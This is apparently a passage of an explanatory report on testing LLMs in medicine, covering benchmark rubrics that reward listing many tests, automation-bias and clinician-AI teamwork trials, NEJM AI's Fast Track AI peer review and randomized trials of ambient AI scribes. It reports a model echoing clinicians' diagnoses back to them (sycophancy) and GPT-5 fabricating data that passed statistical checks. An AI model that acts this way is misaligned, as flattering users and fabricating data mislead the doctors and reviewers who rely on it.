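*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, gives the most detailed criticism of the 89% figure and also appears as a letter on the paper at Science. One management question, about a patient losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items. An abdominal scan earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. Unnecessary tests aren't penalized, so a model that lists everything will collect most of the points, which a doctor who orders only the three tests that matter can't do.

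In one of the NEJM cases, described in the letter, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease. The graders marked the plan "helpful", one step below full marks. In a clinic, a plan like that would be expensive and unpleasant for the patient.

In the management trial, longer answers scored higher, by about 0.3 points per 100 characters. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. That adjustment may remove too much, since doctors will also write more when GPT-4 reminds them of something important. But at 0.3 points per 100 characters, o1-preview's answers would have to be about 16,000 characters longer per case, or several pages, to explain its 48-point lead over the unaided physicians. The rate may differ for a model, but GPT-4 also tends to write long answers, and it scored only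 42% on the same rubric. Length probably explains some of o1-preview's lead, but not most of it.

Allenlimd's letter goes too far in places. It says the earlier physicians answered different cases, which isn't true of the management and landmark experiments. It also counts the landmark result among those where the model's advantage was "small or absent", although the estimated lead was 20 points. The point about unnecessary tests is stronger. Goh and colleagues acknowledged that their rubric didn't penalize wrong answers, and checked separately for harm. They found little difference between the groups, with 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it potentially causing severe harm. The Science paper reports no similar check for o1-preview's management answers.

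### When the advice is wrong

In the Goh trials, doctors would usually have scored higher if they had accepted more of the model's advice. But doctors also risk accepting bad advice, which researchers call automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT. One group received sound suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases. The newsletter writer bhargavpatelmd gives the average scores as 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice.

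Training and the freedom to ignore the model didn't protect these doctors. But both groups had a model, so the trial can't show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. Most hospitals also wouldn't consider a tool that is badly wrong in half of cases. How often current models err depends on the task. In NOHARM, a benchmark built from 100 real requests from primary care doctors to specialists, responses from the worst of 31 models could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases.

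A better design can reduce under-use. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), reused the landmark cases with 70 clinicians and a customized GPT-4. The clinician and the model each analysed the case, and the model then listed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed and critiqued both. Clinicians averaged 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with ordinary references. The model alone scored 87%, not significantly more than either group. The 75% came from the first answers of the same clinicians who later saw the model's analysis, so part of their gain may come from considering the case a second time.

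Even here, when the model gave the second opinion, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, though they rose in 52.

The order also affected the model's answers. The researchers checked 58 cases to see whether the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the clinician had answered first and in 3% when the model had. Some of that overlap may be genuine agreement, but it looks a lot like the sycophancy Manrai warns about, in which a model repeats users' beliefs back to them. A sycophantic model is less useful as a second opinion because it repeats the doctor's mistakes and makes the doctor more confident in them. An ordinary benchmark doesn't detect this because it gives the model the case without anyone's opinion.

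### Partner or replacement?

Manrai expects doctors and models to work together, even though companies selling the technology may say it will replace doctors. "I think humans want humans to guide them through life-or-death decisions," he said, according to Harvard Magazine, and he also mentioned choices that affect how patients work or how they play with their children.

That prediction about what patients want may well be right, but it doesn't show that doctors should check or overrule the model's diagnosis. A patient could want a doctor to talk through the options and still prefer that the diagnosis come from the most accurate source, human or not.

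Rodman is more open to letting the model work alone. He told the magazine that humans will do some tasks better, AI will consistently do others better, and some will go best with both, but that he doesn't know in advance which are which. In October 2026 he and Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia argued in Annals of Internal Medicine that AI may take over more of diagnosis, but that a clinician must still answer for the decisions that follow. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they consider this responsibility real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision".

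The physician and health policy scholar Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors argued in JAMA in August 2026 that AI alone will probably outperform doctors, including those who use AI. They forecast that autonomous AI will be ready for some real medical tasks by 2030 (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). Robert Wachter, a physician who debated them, agreed that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases. But he objected in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) that they undervalue what physicians offer beyond diagnosing patients and choosing treatments.

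Deference could also grow with time. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that Eric Poon of Duke Health asked whether accurate diagnostic tools would lead to "some kind of deskilling". A doctor who is out of practice at diagnosing would struggle to notice the model's errors. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at MetroHealth, replied that he once had the same worry about colleagues who trained on keyhole surgery and couldn't open an abdomen, but better technology later made open surgery less necessary. His example is reassuring only if the models' errors become rare before doctors lose the ability to catch them.

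### The trial arms that would settle it

A trial that compares clinicians with and without the model shows whether access to it helps. To show whether clinicians improve on the model, the trial needs a third group, in which the model proposes the diagnosis and plan and a clinician steps in only to stop something unsafe.

If clinicians with the model do better than both other groups, partnership of the kind Manrai describes is worthwhile. If they do better than unaided clinicians but worse than the lightly supervised model, they are probably overruling good advice, and Emanuel's prediction holds for that task. If they do worse than unaided clinicians, the model is misleading or distracting them. The result could easily differ between reading a triage note and planning end-of-life care, so Rodman's three categories need testing task by task.

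Researchers would also need to know why a group did well or badly. They could ask clinicians in a sample of cases to record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, then count how often the clinician and the model each changed a right answer to a wrong one. Everett and colleagues' results suggest hiding that first diagnosis from the model. The 2025 Goh paper proposes adding a comparison group of doctors prompted to pause and reconsider without AI, because some of the benefit may come from slowing down.

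The lightly supervised group is the hardest to justify with real patients. Researchers could begin with written cases and then move to low-risk decisions, with a clinician approving each plan before it reaches the patient. Adding a third group of equal size would also require 50% more patients, and the difference between a supervised model and a doctor using one may be small. The management trial left a 16-point range for the difference, and it measured scores on written cases rather than patients' health.

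## What does he ask of journals and health systems?

Trials with two or three groups cost far more than benchmark studies, and researchers have little reason to run them if they can get the same publication with a benchmark. Journals can change that through what they accept, and Manrai helps edit one that is trying to do so.

Beam, Drazen and colleagues (2023), including Manrai, announced NEJM AI in an NEJM editorial. Isaac Kohane, its editor-in-chief, had turned down an earlier invitation to start such a journal because he thought too few AI studies would matter to clinicians. According to Harvard Medical School's *Isaac Kohane will lead journal’s foray to illuminate pressing questions*, the journal would analyse emerging evidence to inform the decisions of clinicians and regulators.

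In a 2024 webinar, Manrai said that algorithms must be "not just innovative, but also rigorously tested for efficacy and safety", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Navigating the future of evidence-based AI in healthcare* (2024). The company, which offers institutional subscriptions to the journal, added its own view that some trials should treat AI like a new drug. Manrai was stating a principle, and the journal's rules on trials came from his fellow editors.

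### Registering trials in advance

David Ouyang and Joseph Hogan wrote an NEJM AI editorial titled "We Need More Randomized Clinical Trials of AI". In another editorial, Jeffrey Drazen and Charlotte Haug wrote that researchers must have registered such a trial for it to be published if it began enrolling in January 2025 or later.

Researchers register a trial by describing it in a public database, ideally before the first participant joins. They state whom they will study and which outcome they will use to judge whether the tool worked. A company can still decline to publish a disappointing result, but anyone can see that the trial took place and ask what happened.

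Registration also makes it harder to choose the main outcome after seeing the data. Suppose a tool has no effect and researchers test it on ten independent outcomes, each at the usual 5% significance level. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Without a public record of the plan, they could present that outcome as the one they had meant to test.

This protection depends on the date. A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) began on 4 November 2024, too early for the journal's rule to apply. Syfrah, a website that copies registry records, lists the date of first submission as 9 December, five weeks after the start of a trial that lasted less than nine weeks. In another copy of the record, on the website Power, the team says it "pre-registered" the project. The team could have seen some of the results, but not all of them, before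 it submitted its plan.

### A decision in seven days

The Kenyan trial's paper was accepted nearly six months after submission. In a December 2025 editorial, "Accelerating Science with Human + AI Review", Manrai, Ouyang, Hogan and Kohane proposed Fast Track as a remedy for such delays.

The editors look for preprints they think are likely to merit publication and invite the authors to submit them. Authors who agree to have AI review their work get a decision within seven days. One human editor and two LLMs each review the paper, and the editorial board discusses the reviews and decides. The journal then publishes the prompts and the models' responses in an appendix. The newsletter Scalene (2025) called this the most impressive part.

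The first two papers were randomized trials of ambient AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's note. One came from UCLA and the other from the University of Wisconsin. Kohane said that the models made no mistakes, and that one model focused on the statistics and the other on how far the findings would generalize. The board accepted both papers and asked for changes that the models had recommended.

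Fast Track shortens only part of the delay, because a one-week review doesn't reduce the time researchers spend analysing and writing up their data. The UCLA trial ended in January 2025, and its paper appeared more than ten months later, in late November. A one-week review would have helped the Kenyan team more. Because the editors invite papers that are already public as preprints, Fast Track speeds up the editors' verdict but doesn't speed up access to the results.

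The two acceptances are also weak evidence of how good the reviews are. The editors had picked papers they expected to accept, so nobody learned whether the process would stop a bad one. Giving the models papers with planted errors would be more informative. Scalene describes a test of this kind on a different AI checker. About 83% of the mistakes the checker flagged were real, but it found only 60% of the errors researchers had inserted. A checker like that can help editors, as long as they don't assume that an unflagged paper is sound.

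Computer scientists have tried AI review on a much larger scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a pilot at the AI conference AAAI-26, with 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and committee members. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. That is encouraging, but people can like a review that misses a paper's main flaw. According to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), the computer scientist James Zou found that AI is good at spotting gaps but that judgment calls still need humans. Fast Track divides the work roughly this way.

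Fraud is a harder problem. Kohane predicts in *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing* that AI will write better reviews than most current reviewers do, but he also got GPT-5 to fabricate data that passed every statistical test he tried. A human or AI reviewer who sees only the manuscript would probably miss the fabrication, and a seven-day deadline leaves little time to ask for the raw data.

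Fast Track's use of LLMs is somewhat at odds with the benchmarks editorial, in which Manrai objected to AI models grading other models. A human editor also reads the paper, which avoids the most serious form of the problem. But two LLMs may miss the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

### The two scribe trials

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 UCLA physicians in 14 specialties to two months of Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or usual care. Their main outcome was the time physicians spent writing each note.

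The Wisconsin trial was smaller, with 48 physicians and 18 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. All 66 got a scribe made by the company Abridge and were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13. In this stepped-wedge design, clinicians still waiting serve as the comparison group, so a hospital can run a trial without denying anyone the tool. The two main outcomes in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) were professional fulfilment and a burnout score that combines exhaustion with disengagement from other people.

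The table shows each scribe's effect relative to no scribe, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The Wisconsin figures come from Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

| Scribe | Time writing notes | Exhaustion or burnout score |
|---|---|---|
| DAX (UCLA) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −0.32 on a 0–4 scale (−0.55 to −0.08) |
| Nabla (UCLA) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −0.23 on a 0–4 scale (−0.46 to +0.01) |
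| Abridge (Wisconsin) | −0.36 hours a day (−0.55 to −0.17) | −0.44 on a 1–5 scale (−0.62 to −0.25) |

The time savings at UCLA were small. In UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds for doctors with Nabla and by 18 seconds for those without a scribe. The difference is about 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes over a day with 20 patients.

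Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, though. If all the time saved came from those visits, the saving was closer to 80 seconds per visit. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports a similar pattern in a study of five hospitals, where clinicians who used a scribe in more than half their visits saved the most time. Neither result proves that wider use would save more, because doctors may already reserve the scribe for visits where it helps.

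DAX users did not clearly save time, but their exhaustion scores improved at least as much as those of Nabla users. Talking to a patient without typing may be less tiring, even if the note takes as long to finish. But the doctors also knew which group they were in, and those who got a tool they wanted may have answered the survey more favourably. Lukac and colleagues treat the burnout results as provisional and want larger trials at several centres to confirm them.

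In Wisconsin the burnout score fell clearly. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.28, which just excludes zero. But the researchers had split the usual 5% error allowance between their two main outcomes, so each had to pass a stricter 2.5% test, and fulfilment failed. Without that rule, they could have reported both outcomes as successes.

UW Health was less careful in its publicity. *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* says the scribe cut documentation time by 30 minutes a day, but the trial found a reduction of about 21 minutes in time spent on notes. The 30-minute figure matches the reduction in work outside normal hours, which was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the highest 3% of daily observations.

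The Wisconsin clinicians were also good candidates for a scribe because they had to be willing to use it, complete the training and see at least 20 patients a week. They used it for a median of 71% of their notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA, which probably explains some of the larger saving.

### What the scribe trials leave unknown about patients

Companies sell scribes to reduce paperwork, so note-writing time and burnout are reasonable main outcomes. They would not be enough for a tool that suggests diagnoses, and even for a scribe they don't measure what happens when the note is wrong.

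UCLA doctors reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. According to UCLA Health, the most common were omissions and wrong pronouns. A wrong pronoun is usually harmless, but an omitted penicillin allergy could hurt someone months later at a different clinic, after the trial has ended. Doctors used the two scribes in about 15,000 visits and reported one mild safety event. This is reassuring about obvious, immediate harm, but harm is reported only if someone notices it and traces it to the note.

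Medical Economics (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians found omissions in 18% of AI-drafted notes, but human notes have gaps too. To know whether 18% is worse than usual, researchers would have to record visits in both groups and compare each finished note with what the patient and doctor said. The Wisconsin team rated the quality of 7,966 notes and found an average accuracy of 4.44 out of 5. Its trial materials list an LLM as the judge of note quality, so this evidence has the weakness Manrai warned about in his benchmarks editorial.

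Patients seemed to accept the scribes. Fewer than 10% declined at UCLA, and only 22 did in Wisconsin. The Wisconsin team also sent 856 interview invitations and interviewed 20 patients, who described their clinicians as more attentive, though patients who liked their visit may have been more likely to reply. UCLA has since registered an analysis of patient experience, *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (ISRCTN, 2026). Patient experience is not the same as health, however, and newer trials continue to focus on clinicians. At Duke, *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure burnout, workflow satisfaction and efficient documentation among 160 clinicians.

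### What hospitals should do

In the Science paper, Manrai and his co-authors advise health systems to invest in computing infrastructure and in designing how clinicians and AI interact. They also want monitoring that covers safety, efficiency and cost as well as accuracy.

The first two recommendations are partly about whether people will use the tool properly. A model can't review a record that the hospital's systems don't deliver in time, and in Kenya officers often disregarded valid alerts. Monitoring matters because a tool can change after the hospital has tested it. Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor controls the scribe and may update it without notice, so it may behave differently in week 15 than in week 2.

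The Wisconsin group has published a guide for other hospitals, *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*. It includes trial protocols, consent forms, training materials and statistical code, and it puts researchers and hospital managers in the same working groups. A dashboard tracks how often clinicians use the scribe and how accurate the documentation is.

The best argument for the dashboard comes from a fault described in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025), in which a change to a note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis coding from 79% to 35%. The team redesigned the template and retrained users, and accuracy recovered. The problem arose from how the hospital had fitted the software into its records, so no benchmark of the scribe would have revealed it.

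The team also looks for slower changes using difference-in-differences. Suppose scribe users start spending three more minutes a day on notes, while colleagues without the scribe spend two more because it is flu season. Only the one-minute difference might be due to the scribe. The team applies this comparison to time in notes, work outside normal hours and use of the tool, and a significant shift prompts an investigation.

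The method needs clinicians who don't have the scribe, and they become scarce as a hospital extends the tool to everyone. UW Health now has about 800 users, up from 66 in the trial. The three measures would also miss a scribe that began leaving out allergies without slowing anyone down, so someone still has to read a sample of notes. Wisconsin uses its own LLM to audit diagnosis codes, and the model's scores correlated closely with those of professional coders (r = 0.97). This means the model and the coders rank notes in nearly the same order, but the model could still be consistently too lenient.

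Costs are easier to track. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of clinicians using virtual scribes fell from 250 to 35 and that costs fell by $4.4 million. Whether saved time helps patients depends on how the hospital uses it. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a multisite study in which clinicians with scribes spent 13.4 fewer minutes on records per eight hours of scheduled care and saw about one extra patient every two weeks. A manager might count the extra visit as the benefit, but a tired doctor would rather go home earlier.

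Not every hospital has Wisconsin's statisticians or its federal research grant. The free playbook lowers the cost of starting, but someone must still investigate when a measure changes. UCLA offers a simpler model, at least for purchasing decisions. It ran its trial before choosing a scribe for the whole system, and the registry entry describes the project's main purpose as improving quality and operations, not research.

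Hospitals can't leave all of this to the US Food and Drug Administration. Under the agency's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support, software that makes recommendations from a patient's record can fall outside medical device regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on the software. The hospital then has to find out for itself whether the tool works and whether busy clinicians review the basis for its recommendations.

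Neither Manrai's webinar remark about rigorous testing nor the Science paper's advice to health systems included a numerical threshold for deployment. A single threshold would make little sense for both a scribe and a tool that assesses chest pain. But without any threshold, a hospital can easily justify keeping software it has already paid for. The Wisconsin team decided before its trial how large an improvement in well-being would be worth detecting. A hospital could likewise write down, before it starts using a tool, what rate of serious errors would make it stop.
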